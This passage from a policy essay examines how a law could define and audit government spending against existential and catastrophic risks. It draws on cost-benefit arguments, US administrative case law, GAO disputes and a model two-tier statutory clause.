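American officials have faced a similar question about regulation. The White House budget office's Circular A-4 tells agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. A 2023 draft told them to look far enough ahead to cover all the "important" effects "likely" to result. In *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) of the Institute for Law & AI, formerly the Legal Priorities Project, feared that analysts would read those two words as excluding catastrophes. They asked the budget office to say that both words cover catastrophic and existential threats, even very unlikely ones, and to set a minimum period for every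 analysis. They cite research in which people judged bad events less likely the further in the future they were.

The discount rate, which reduces the value of future benefits for every year of waiting, can act as a hidden time limit. Preventing $1 billion of damage a century from now is worth about $1.2 million today at a rate of 7% a year, $52 million at 3% and $138 million at 2%. Winter and colleagues favour considering a rate of zero where harm is irreversible. They argue that discounting makes sense when people can invest a resource and have more of it later, which is impossible once the resource is gone for good. They also note the objection that a zero rate can encourage governments to postpone protection, since benefits would count just as much if they came later.

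The final version of November 2023 went part of the way, setting a discount rate of 2% that fell gradually to 1.1% for effects from 2164, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. The office has withdrawn the 2023 text, although EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that experts consider the order inconsistent with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. Circular A-94, the separate guidance for federal spending programmes, is closer to a spending duty. The White House lists a memorandum of 8 April 2025 that rescinded and reinstated it. An analyst who uses the 2003 rates will place very little value on protecting people a century from now.

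### The cost-benefit case for a broad definition

A legislature could avoid all four gaps by adopting a broad definition, and Shulman and Thornley argue that it would lose little by doing so. They claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies large spending to prevent catastrophes that kill billions, and that this spending would remove most of the existential risk that governments could remove at any price.

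Their calculation starts from Ord's estimates for the next century of a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk of at least one, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Each catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a population of fewer than 9 billion, so an American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

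They then price a package of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, research on AI safety and a network to monitor American wastewater for new pathogens. The package costs about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume it lowers the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
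| Fall in each American's risk of death (5/9 of 0.1 points) | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | $646 billion |
| Cost | $400 billion |

These inputs are mostly cautious. The life value is the lowest in the Department of Transportation's range, the discount rate is the highest that federal guidance suggested, and benefits to foreigners are excluded. Shulman and Thornley's own best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a life value of $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The weak input is the size of the risk reduction, which they support only by saying it seems plausible.

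The claim about existential risk depends on two observations. Many of the measures that do most to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research, are also cheap ways to save people now alive. Protective measures also overlap, so each additional one reduces the risk by less. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance remove 0.5 percentage points. If a monitoring network has already halved the second chance, the same laboratories remove only 0.25 points.

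If this is right, legislators do not need to write "extinction" into a law to fund work that prevents it. A definition based on billions of deaths would cover nearly all the best measures, and voters would not have to accept any theory about the value of future generations. But Shulman and Thornley have in mind a government that funds every measure whose benefits exceed its costs, whereas a spending duty fixes the amount first and lets any qualifying programme count towards it. Their package costs at most $40 billion a year, about an eighth of the $319 billion that a 1% duty would require from the United States, and they do not show that the rest would go to comparable measures.

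### Ord's replies

When Shulman and Thornley posted a version of the paper online, Ord agreed that concern for people alive today justifies substantial spending, but doubted that it justifies as much as they think.

Ord's simplest objection is that the calculation suits a large, rich country. The United Kingdom has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government values each life at about a fifth as much, so its benefits would be around 25 times smaller. Even the favourable American benefit-cost ratio of 20 to 1 would then fall below 1 to 1. This slightly overstates the problem, since over a third of the package's itemised cost is for monitoring American water, which would presumably be cheaper to do in Britain. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost of measures that none would fund alone. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard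 to reach, even when every party would gain.

Ord also pointed out that a cost-benefit test applies to each part of a package. If the package as a whole only just passes, its weaker parts probably fail, and the government should fund less than the whole package. Shulman and Thornley can reply that the package passes by a wide margin on their less cautious figures.

Another objection is that officials usually distrust large funding decisions based on speculative estimates. Recent events support Ord here. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on certain health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for better methods, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency thought the old method conveyed more certainty than the evidence allowed. Estimates of the harm from air pollution rest on far more data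 than any estimate of the chance that AI kills 5 billion people.

Ord's broader disagreement is about what governments may care about. Many moral traditions treat human extinction as especially bad, including those that value an unbroken partnership between generations, and elected leaders may act on ideals before most voters share them. Ord saw nothing undemocratic in arguing for spending on behalf of future people, and his book suggests that 1% of world output might be a good long-term target. Shulman and Thornley also want people to make that case to the public, but they object to governments imposing costs well beyond what citizens are willing to pay. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear.

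### Refuges

Even on Shulman and Thornley's account, ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not justify some measures. Their main example is the refuge, a large, well-supplied shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. In a disaster that killed nearly everyone, refuges would save only a small portion of the people now alive, so they are a poor way to protect the present population. But they could keep such a disaster from ending humanity's future.

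A broad definition based on deaths may miss refuges, because a refuge for a few thousand people does not change the chance that 5 billion die. Under an effect test based only on that chance, it would earn no credit. The purpose test in the count of the American budget avoided this by also crediting work that helps people survive such a catastrophe. Even if refuges qualified, a minister could meet the same duty with hospitals or flood walls, which voters can see and use. An extinction-only law, despite its gaps, would plainly cover refuges.

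Shulman and Thornley would base funding for refuges on altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would pay to uphold a moral commitment that brings them no direct benefit. The US Department of Justice provided a precedent for counting this when it assessed rules on wheelchair access. It noted that the benefits would justify the costs if people who did not use wheelchairs were willing to pay pennies each. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the survival of civilisation, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

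The $5 would be only about half of 1% of the illustrative American duty, and nobody has measured it. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and the share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences. These answers show some concern for the far future, but people who feel that concern may not want to pay for a bunker.

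### Why money goes to familiar disasters

When a broad category includes both common and rare disasters, officials have several reasons to spend on the common ones. Refuges are an extreme case of this problem.

People usually prepare for what has just happened. Witnesses who sent written evidence to the UK Parliament described a tendency to "fight the last battle" and then to reduce their efforts as the disaster recedes. Hilton gives the example of financial rules, which governments often tighten after a crisis and loosen before the next one. Some civil servants told Hilton that decision-makers would not engage with a risk unless officials could describe it as concrete and imminent.

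Officials' methods can have the same effect. The British assessment scored deaths from one to five, and five meant more than 1,000. An accident that killed 1,500 people would get the same score as Covid-19, which Hilton calculates would have reached seven or eight if the scale had continued. A minister comparing these scores would see little reason to put the rarer and much larger danger first. Planners also chose their worst case for influenza partly by asking what it was reasonable for the National Health Service to prepare for.

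Auditors can make the underfunding worse if they demand proof of results. A flood agency can show how many houses its walls protected last winter, but an agency that prevents a catastrophe has nothing visible to show, a problem Leigh noted for ministers.

This is less of a problem where one measure helps against both familiar and extreme threats. Shulman and Thornley note that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Their pandemic measures cost less than that and would also help against an engineered virus. But they add that much existing American spending on biological threats is ill-suited to the most extreme ones, so concern about familiar diseases does not reliably lead to funding for the tools needed against extreme ones.

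### How far the worthwhile measures extend

So far the good measures have been fairly obvious, such as vaccines, AI safety research and refuges. If there were no others, a narrow definition could list them. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) ask how many other ways there are to improve the far future. They reach few firm conclusions, but they include a useful survey of indirect ways to reduce existential risk from technology.

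Better education might produce voters who demand sensible policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and scientists to carry them out. Better forecasting could give earlier warning of dangerous AI. Cultural exchange between great powers might make war less popular. Faster economic growth is also often proposed, but it may not reduce these risks, because it could just as easily bring dangerous technology sooner, before the people in charge are ready to handle it.

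Public health is the best-supported example. More than half of the world's countries lacked health systems that met the minimum standards of the International Health Regulations. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie studied the cost of bringing them all up to standard, which would help detect a pandemic wherever it began. On most published estimates of the extinction risk, the project would save more lives per dollar than anti-malarial bed nets, even counting only its effect on extinction. Greaves and Tarsney find this convincing. Yet a clinic in a poor country would almost certainly fail a strict purpose test, since most of its patients have ordinary illnesses.

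As with preventing great power war, governments already spend heavily on many of these measures, so another billion dollars for schools would probably do little to reduce existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney see more promise in long-term forecasting, which few people fund, and in health systems in poor countries, which are badly underfunded. A definition based on outcomes does not distinguish schools from forecasting, because both plausibly reduce the same risk. They differ in how much other people already spend on them, and that changes over time.

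Greaves and Tarsney conclude that most of the well-supported ways to improve the far future involve reducing existential risk from technology, but that this category is "itself quite broad". One of the few exceptions they find plausible is investing money for people in the future to spend, possibly on dangers that do not exist yet. Their argument concerns philanthropists, but a government could do something similar with a reserve fund. A duty to spend a fixed share of income every year would rule this out unless the law counted deposits as spending. Greaves and Tarsney also warn that someone might seize such a fund before it could be used, and a finance minister short of cash might be tempted to do so.

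## Drafting a definition that can be audited

A spending definition can be audited if an outsider, working from the accounts, would reach roughly the total the government reports. Drafters have several ways to get closer to this standard, but most reduce either over-inclusion or under-inclusion while somewhat increasing the other.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule settles the answer in advance, as a speed limit does, while a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, leaves the answer to whoever applies it later. "Spending on the activities in this schedule" is a rule, and "spending that materially reduces existential risk" is a standard. Rules take a lot of work to write and give bad results in cases their drafters did not foresee. Standards are quick to write and can fit new cases, but people have to argue about how they apply every time.

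A vague standard can become almost as predictable as a rule if courts apply it often enough. US environmental law requires a detailed study before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), a federal district judge in Hawaii had to decide whether American funding of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was such an action. Three decades of lawsuits had not produced an exact threshold, but earlier judges had refused to find a major federal action where federal money paid for 10%, 6% or 1.6% of a project. The United States had contributed $531 million to the $5.84 billion collider, about 9%, and had no vote on how to run it. The judge held that this was not a major federal action.

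A spending duty would probably produce too few disputes for that to happen, and the government would be applying the definition to itself. Both are reasons to use a rule for counting money. A standard is more useful for deciding what goes on the list of things that count, because that decision comes up less often and needs judgement.

### Naming activities instead of outcomes

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for precise rules in a neighbouring area. It criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, by defining it as whatever could lead to human extinction. It argues that a law that depends on that outcome takes effect only when nobody is left to enforce it.

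Nuclear agreements avoid the problem by limiting the steps that come before a catastrophe. They forbid test explosions of any yield and set thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The lawyer wants similar thresholds for AI and gives the ability to replicate without human help as an example. Without them, company lawyers would look for gaps, as they do in tax law, where firms get away with "maybe 80%" of what the law was meant to stop, according to a guess in the post.

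A ban on AI systems that *could* cause extinction can apply before they do, so the point about timing is overstated even for AI, although it is hard to prove in advance that a given system could cause extinction. The point does not apply to spending, because a government can pay for prevention at any time.

The argument about avoidance does apply here, because a finance ministry that is short of a target has much the same incentive to get around the rules as a company's tax department. The phrase "whatever lowers the risk of extinction" gives it plenty of room to do so. The remedy is also similar: just as a treaty names kilograms of plutonium, a spending law can name activities whose cost appears in the accounts, such as testing wastewater for new pathogens, checking warheads under a treaty or stockpiling respirators.

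A spending law can tolerate more error than a ban. If companies avoided 80% of an AGI ban, it might be no better than no ban. If the US government avoided 80% of a 1% spending duty, it would still have to fund about $64 billion of real work. A spending law can therefore accept some imprecision in exchange for covering dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A law that names specific activities can also be evaded, because a government could buy cheap respirators that do not fit. The accounts would show that the money went to the right sort of thing, but not that it did any good.

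### A closed list and the power to change it

A closed list covers only the activities it names, which prevents most over-inclusion. But the list may omit the next danger, as the British government found with pandemics other than influenza. The usual fix is to let a public body add and remove items without a new statute.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the US Supreme Court (2024) ended the forty-year-old practice of accepting a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide the meaning themselves, although an interpretation that the agency has held consistently since the law's early days may help persuade them. But if Congress expressly gives an agency the power to define a term, judges check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (Hickman and Wildermuth,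 2025) describes this as a more restrained kind of review that arguably echoes the old practice.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* examined 91 cases from the 14 months after the decision. Agencies' readings prevailed in 57% of them, down from more than 70% under the old practice. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court found that Congress had given them discretion, but four of the 19 in which it found the wording clear. These numbers are small, but they suggest that whoever is given express power to define existential risk spending will usually get its way. If Congress gave that power to the White House budget office, the government could write its own definition and judges would mostly let it stand.

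A commission that fills in a statutory definition cannot override the statute, as the Supreme Court's *Rutherford v. United States* (2026) shows. Congress lets judges release prisoners early for "extraordinary and compelling" reasons, and asked the US Sentencing Commission to describe what those are. In 2023 the Commission added unusually long sentences to its list, including sentences that would be shorter under a later change in the law. But Congress had chosen not to apply the change in question to people already sentenced, and the Court held by six votes to three that the Commission could not get around that choice. Similarly, if a spending law set a general definition of work against extinction and left a commission to list the work that meets it, a court could strike out an item such as motorways.

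The Commission's history also shows a weakness in the device. It lost its quorum shortly after a 2018 reform and did not update its list until 2023. In the meantime, most courts decided that the old list did not apply to requests from prisoners themselves. A president who disliked a list of existential risks could let it go out of date by not filling posts on the body that maintains it.

### Two tiers, each with its own minimum

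Separate tiers can reduce both errors. One tier would cover extinction and comparable losses, and the other would cover disasters that kill, say, a tenth of humanity. With a spending minimum for each, a government could not use flood walls or hospital beds to meet the part of the duty meant for refuges, and a pandemic that left survivors would still fall under the law. The drawback is a second boundary to argue about. NATO's experience also suggests that governments will meet the minimum for the looser tier first.

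Arvidsson (2023) raises two objections to thresholds of this kind in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis in law at City, University of London. Arvidsson argues that organisations whose work might cause human extinction should face unusually heavy obligations, because the stakes include everyone who might live in future. The first objection is that such organisations will simply deny that their work could kill everyone. The second draws on the American judge Richard Posner, who considered a special appeal court for scientific cases and expected "endless haggling" over which cases belonged in it.

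Arvidsson replies that regulators do not wait for proof that an accident will happen, so they should not demand proof that it would kill everyone. In Arvidsson's view, it should be enough that the catastrophe could interfere with humanity's ability to survive. This is a fair answer in regulation, where an organisation gains by denying the danger. But under a spending law a ministry gains by asserting the danger, and it could use Arvidsson's reply to claim credit for work on almost any large disaster. Tiers make this dispute matter less, since a programme that misses the top tier can still count in the one below.

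The thesis also considers the objection that a law tied to extinction would be too narrow. Few catastrophes could kill everyone, so the obligations would bind few organisations, and they fit badly with natural hazards, deliberate attacks and disasters with several causes. Arvidsson does not spell out a reply to this objection, and the thesis deliberately concentrates on human accidents. The poor fit is not a problem for spending, because a duty of care needs someone who creates the danger, whereas a government can pay to search for asteroids. The small number of qualifying catastrophes is still a problem, and it is a reason to keep the minimum for the top tier small.

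### Military spending and the main purpose

One sentence expressly excluding general military defence would remove the largest dispute. It has to exclude the activity and not just the defence ministry's spending, because $38.2 billion of the American nuclear weapons budget goes through the Department of Energy. The exclusion would also leave out warhead security and arms control verification, but naming them as exceptions would mostly fix that.

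Drafters sometimes worry that excluding one thing implies that everything else counts. The prisoners in Rutherford's case argued that because Congress had said rehabilitation alone was not a reason for release, it had allowed every other reason. The Supreme Court disagreed, but it also said that such inferences depend on context, so a careful drafter would add a sentence ruling the inference out.

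A main-purpose rule covers the remaining civilian spending. It works best where somebody wrote down the purpose and the amount beforehand. For 2025, Congress provided $137 million for wind energy and $318 million for solar, but the Department of Energy planned to spend $29.8 million and $41.9 million. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the department had to follow Congress's amounts, according to EIN Presswire's *GAO Investigation Requested by Murray, Kaptur Confirms Energy Department Illegally Steered Funding*, a press release from two members of Congress who had asked for the ruling. The auditors only had to compare two sets of figures, which is much easier than deciding what a programme is really for. A spending law should therefore require a separate budget line for each activity that counts.

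The size of the unit being judged also matters. A ministry could split the cost of an army base until one part, such as a shelter, had a qualifying main purpose, or merge ten projects so that one project's purpose qualified them all. Judging the purpose of each budget line as the legislature voted it prevents both.

### Partial counting and a baseline

Partial counting credits a fixed fraction of a programme's cost. It suits work with mixed benefits, such as a disease surveillance network, and it kept the EU's overstated climate total lower than full credit would have. But it gives governments an incentive to cut these programmes. If disease surveillance counts at 10%, a government that cut $10 billion from it would lose only $1 billion of credit, which it could replace by spending $1 billion on dedicated work on engineered viruses. It would still comply and save $9 billion, though the country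 might be less safe. Where engineers can work out the extra cost of protecting something against a catastrophe, counting that cost is better than guessing a fraction.

An additionality rule counts only spending above a baseline, so a ministry gains nothing by relabelling programmes it already had. It can still relabel increases in spending, however. The president's 2027 budget request would add $251 billion to defence, three-quarters of the $333 billion that a 1% duty would require that year. A baseline therefore cannot replace the military exclusion.

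It also treats some governments unfairly. A country that already spends well on pandemic defences gets no credit for them, while one that expects the law can cut its programmes first and then restore them as new. Using average spending over several years before the bill's introduction as the baseline makes this harder. The baseline must also rise with inflation. If prices rise 3% a year, maintaining a $40 billion programme will cost $53.8 billion after ten years. A baseline fixed in dollars would count the extra $13.8 billion as new spending, although it buys no more protection.

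The law also has to specify when money counts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii did not count money that agencies had budgeted for the collider's later operation, because the agencies had not irreversibly committed it. A similar rule would stop the US government from assigning its $156.2 billion of extra defence money to whichever year fell short. The same problem could arise with any multi-year fund.

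### Who could go to court

The best-known attempt to bring an extinction risk before a court began in March 2008, when Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued two federal agencies, a US laboratory and CERN, the European organisation that built the Large Hadron Collider. They claimed that the collider might produce a small black hole, a "strangelet" that would convert the Earth into exotic matter, or a magnetic particle that would set off a runaway reaction. They asked the court to stop the collider until the agencies had carried out the environmental review required for major federal actions. A CERN safety group had found no basis for any of these fears.

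According to Arvidsson, no court considered whether the danger was real. The first judge dismissed the case in September 2008 because the American contribution was too small to trigger the review. Wagner appealed and lost in August 2010 because he had no standing. A person has standing in a US federal court only if they have suffered an injury or face a real threat of one, the defendant caused it, and a ruling could put it right. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints the decision, in which the judges required a "credible threat of harm" and held that a speculative fear was not enough. They added that the United States did not control CERN, so an order against American agencies would not have stopped the machine.

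Arvidsson considers this a significant barrier to similar cases, because much of existential risk comes from scenarios whose probability nobody can state precisely. Even a win might have brought only a delay while the agencies completed their paperwork.

Someone who sued because the government had spent too little on preventing extinction would probably do no better. The injury is speculative, everyone else on Earth shares it, and one more research grant might not prevent it. A person who wanted the grant has a stronger claim. Aid organisations sued after the president froze foreign aid, and in *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025) the D.C. Circuit accepted that losing the chance to compete for a pool of money can be an injury. They still lost, because they had no right to bring the claim. The Impoundment Control Act, a 1974 law that limits when presidents can withhold money that Congress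 has approved, leaves enforcement to the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO.

A legislature cannot give the whole public standing, but it could give a right to sue to universities, laboratories and companies that are eligible for the money. They would sue out of self-interest and favour a reading of the definition that was generous to their own fields. That is tolerable, because they would have no reason to defend a government that counted tanks as spending on existential risk.

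### Who certifies the total

The last method counts spending only when an independent auditor certifies it. This takes the counting away from the government that owes the money, as NATO's staff did with Slovenia. The drawback is that it favours work whose results an auditor can see.

Arvidsson's thesis proposes that courts and regulators examine how reliable a risk assessment is, without deciding which scientists are right or how large the risk is. They would ask whether the theory behind it has known gaps, whether the work contains errors, and whether the assessors were careless or had something to gain. An auditor cannot measure a fall in the chance of extinction, but could ask the same questions of a ministry that claimed its programme reduced existential risk.

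Independence is harder to secure in the United States than it used to be. Hickman, Pierce and Walker's *Summer 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* during its 2025–26 term. That 1935 decision let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal by the president. The president might therefore be able to fire members of a certifying commission inside the executive branch for reporting an unwelcome total.

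The GAO is safer in that respect because it belongs to Congress, but its recent record is discouraging. *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the GAO has found 12 violations of the Impoundment Control Act by the Trump administration. In September 2026 the GAO told Congress that it would be unlawful for the president to withhold more than $800 million until the money expired (Boston 25 News, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). A year earlier the Supreme Court had declined to stop the president from withholding $4.9 billion of foreign aid. By mid-November the GAO had not taken the administration to court, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee for comptroller general?*, which cites Politico.

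Ueland is a senior official in the White House budget office, which the GAO accuses of the violations. On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee voted 8–7 to advance his nomination for a 15-year term. Ueland has promised not to be "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody", but 540 former GAO employees have asked senators to abandon the accelerated confirmation. The GAO's 2027 budget request would pay for about 10% fewer staff than the agency had at the end of fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*.

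An auditor's finding does not move money by itself, so the law needs a consequence for a shortfall. The obvious consequence is to add the shortfall to the next year's spending duty. An American drafter would have to be careful, because in 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Comptroller General's figures determined automatic budget cuts. Congress might have to vote on the shortfall.

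### A model clause

The clause below combines these devices. It is an illustration for no particular country, and no legislature has adopted it.

1. Each year the government must spend at least 0.1% of GDP on qualifying activities, on top of the baseline. At least a quarter of this must go to Tier 1.
2. Tier 1 covers work whose main purpose is to prevent, or help people survive, human extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, or permanent worldwide tyranny. Tier 2 covers work whose main purpose is to prevent, or help people survive, any other event that could kill a tenth of the world's population within ten years.
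3. An activity qualifies only if the Schedule names it. An independent commission may add activities that fit subsection 2 and remove those that do not. Additions lapse after three years unless the legislature confirms them.
4. Spending on armed forces or weapons does not qualify, whichever department pays. The exceptions are securing nuclear weapons and materials, verifying arms agreements, and preventing false warnings of attack. Other spending does not qualify merely because this subsection does not exclude it.
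5. Where a budget line pays for a named activity but has a different main purpose, the government may count a tenth of the line. These credits may not exceed a quarter of the duty.
6. The baseline is average qualifying spending, as a share of GDP, in the three years before the bill's introduction. Moving an activity between departments does not make it new.
7. The national auditor certifies the total from money actually spent and publishes reasons. The government must add any shortfall to the next year's duty. Anyone eligible for a grant for a named activity may sue over a shortfall.

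The share is 0.1% rather than 1% because only new money counts. For the United States in 2026, it comes to about $32 billion, of which $8 billion must go to Tier 1. That is slightly less than the maximum cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. A 1% duty on the same terms would soon have ministers looking for ways to pad the total.

The table applies the clause to the same ten lines of the 2026 budget, on the assumption that the Schedule names the three nuclear exceptions, defences against extreme pandemics, the search for very large asteroids, research on keeping control of advanced AI, and continuity of government.

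| Budget line | Amount | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| National defence, total | $903 billion | None | Excluded, apart from the exceptions below |
| Nuclear weapons | $63 billion | None yet | Warhead security has no line of its own |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | $4 billion (assumed) | $4 billion, Tier 2 | Falls under the exceptions |
| Missile defence and warning | $18 billion | None yet | Preventing false alarms has no line of its own |
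| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence | $20 billion (assumed) | $2 billion, Tier 2 | Mostly prepares for ordinary outbreaks, so a tenth counts |
| Planetary defence at NASA | $0.5 billion (assumed) | $0.05 billion, Tier 1 | Much of the search is for smaller asteroids, so a tenth counts |
| Climate mitigation | $20 billion (assumed) | None | Not in the Schedule |
| Protection of critical infrastructure | $10 billion (assumed) | None | Not in the Schedule |
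| Continuity of government | $5 billion (assumed) | $5 billion, Tier 1 | Named activity and main purpose |
| Government work on AI safety | $0.5 billion (assumed) | $0.05 billion, Tier 1 | Much of the testing concerns ordinary flaws, so a tenth counts |

The credits add up to $11.1 billion, compared with $113 billion when the strict purpose test was applied to global harm. If the earlier years were similar, this sum would become the baseline, and the government would have to raise qualifying spending to about $43 billion. The extra $251 billion for defence in the 2027 request would add nothing to the total unless the Pentagon put some of it into the three exceptions.

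### Where the clause still fails

The clause counts only a tenth of the cost of the asteroid search and the AI work, the two programmes most people would name first. Congress could solve this by creating separate budget lines for the largest asteroids and for loss of control of AI, but telescopes find large and small objects in the same survey, so part of the split would be artificial.

Spending on continuity of government makes up 98% of the Tier 1 credit. A government could meet most of its Tier 1 minimum by building better bunkers for its ministers, and because part of that budget is secret, the auditor could not publish full reasons for accepting it. Taking the item off the Schedule would leave a Tier 1 baseline of $0.1 billion, which would be less misleading but would exclude one of the few existing programmes aimed at recovery.

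The military exceptions let the defence ministry count some spending that the definition would otherwise exclude. Once warhead security counts, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy have a reason to create a generous budget line for it. Money they had always spent on guards and locks would then look new, unless the auditor could reconstruct what those cost in the baseline years. The new warning satellites raise a similar problem, since preventing false alarms is only one of their uses.

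The ten-year limit in subsection 2 keeps tobacco out, but it also excludes gradual warming, so climate mitigation gets no credit. Many voters would reject that result. The subsection also leaves out chains of lesser crises, so a programme to keep grain exports flowing during a drought would not count, even though it might prevent a war. The commission could add either activity only by stretching the wording of subsection 2, and a court might then strike down the addition, as the Supreme Court did with one made by the Sentencing Commission.

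The 10% credit also leaves governments with the incentive to cut disease surveillance and replace it with a much smaller dedicated programme. Raising the fraction would weaken that incentive but let more ordinary health spending count.

The clause does not measure whether the money reduces the risk. An auditor could certify $32 billion spent on shelters in the wrong places and respirators that do not fit, and the government would have complied. The clause also cannot bind a later legislature, which could vote less money or repeal the duty.
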